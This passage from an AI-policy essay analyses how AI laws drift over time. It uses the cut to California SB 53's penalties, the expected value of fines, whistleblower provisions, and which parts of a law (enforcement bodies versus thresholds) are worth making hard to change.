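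Fixed fines can also drift, becoming weaker as developers grow. Legislators cut SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million before passing the bill. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the limit applies to each violation and that the penalty depends on severity. If a developer's annual revenue grew from $10 billion to $40 billion, the EU's maximum of 3% of turnover would rise automatically from $300 million to $1.2 billion, while California's would stay at $1 million per violation.

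A small fine deters even less when officials are unlikely to find the violation. If a proper risk assessment costs $3 million, and skipping it carries a one-in-five chance of a $1 million fine, the expected fine is $200,000. A company that weighs only these two amounts would skip the assessment. Concern for its reputation or fear of stricter laws may still persuade it to comply, but the fine would then be only a small part of the reason.

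Asterisk supports a federal whistleblower bill that would let an AI worker go to court if the Labor Department hadn't ruled on a complaint within 180 days. Officials could then no longer defeat a complaint by failing to rule on it. Asterisk concedes that spreading authority this way can also slow a future administration with good policies.

### Whether AI law should be hard to change

Drift may not be a loss if the law's original purpose was a mistake. Leicht argues that nobody yet knows enough to regulate advanced AI comprehensively. He notes that new technology overtook the EU's approach twice, first with general-purpose models and then with reasoning models. He warns that entrenching rules this early could "calcify misguided barriers". He makes an exception for transparency and whistleblower rules, which are useful whatever form the technology takes.

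The usual reply is that companies won't invest in complying with a rule that may soon disappear. Suppose a developer can spend $10 million on a permanent system for security checks and audits that saves $3 million a year, compared with improvising, while the rule is in force. If the rule has a 10% chance of repeal each year, it lasts ten years on average and the system saves $30 million. With a 40% chance, it lasts two and a half years on average and the system saves $7.5 million, which is less than it cost, so the company improvises. Hacker, Pierson and Patashnik all find that policies are more durable when organisations base important decisions on them.

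The reply is strongest for duties with large upfront costs, such as securing a model against theft. It is much weaker for publishing a safety framework, which leading developers did before any law required it. It is also an argument for predictable rules more than for permanent ones. A regulator could change a threshold every year without disrupting anyone's plans if the new figure applied only to training runs that began at least a year later.

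Another problem with making a law easy to change is that the pressure for change comes mostly from one side. When a rule covers too many models, it annoys identifiable companies, which hire lobbyists, and France and Germany took up that cause in the EU. The public is at risk if a rule covers too few models, but nobody knows who would be harmed. Galvin and Hacker find that the losers from drift often organise and push back, though usually only once its effects have become apparent, which for catastrophic risks may be after the catastrophe. An easily changed AI law would therefore probably be loosened more often than tightened, even if its rules were too broad as often as they were too narrow.

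This favours making some parts of a law more durable than others. The power to demand information, the enforcement body and its funding are useful under almost any view of the technology, so making them hard to repeal risks little. Thresholds and test methods go out of date quickly, so someone needs the power to change them. Leicht argued in 2024 that safety advocates should have put more effort into building and protecting government institutions before pushing for binding rules. Such institutions attracted less opposition than regulation did, which suggests that the parts most worth protecting may also be among the easier to pass.
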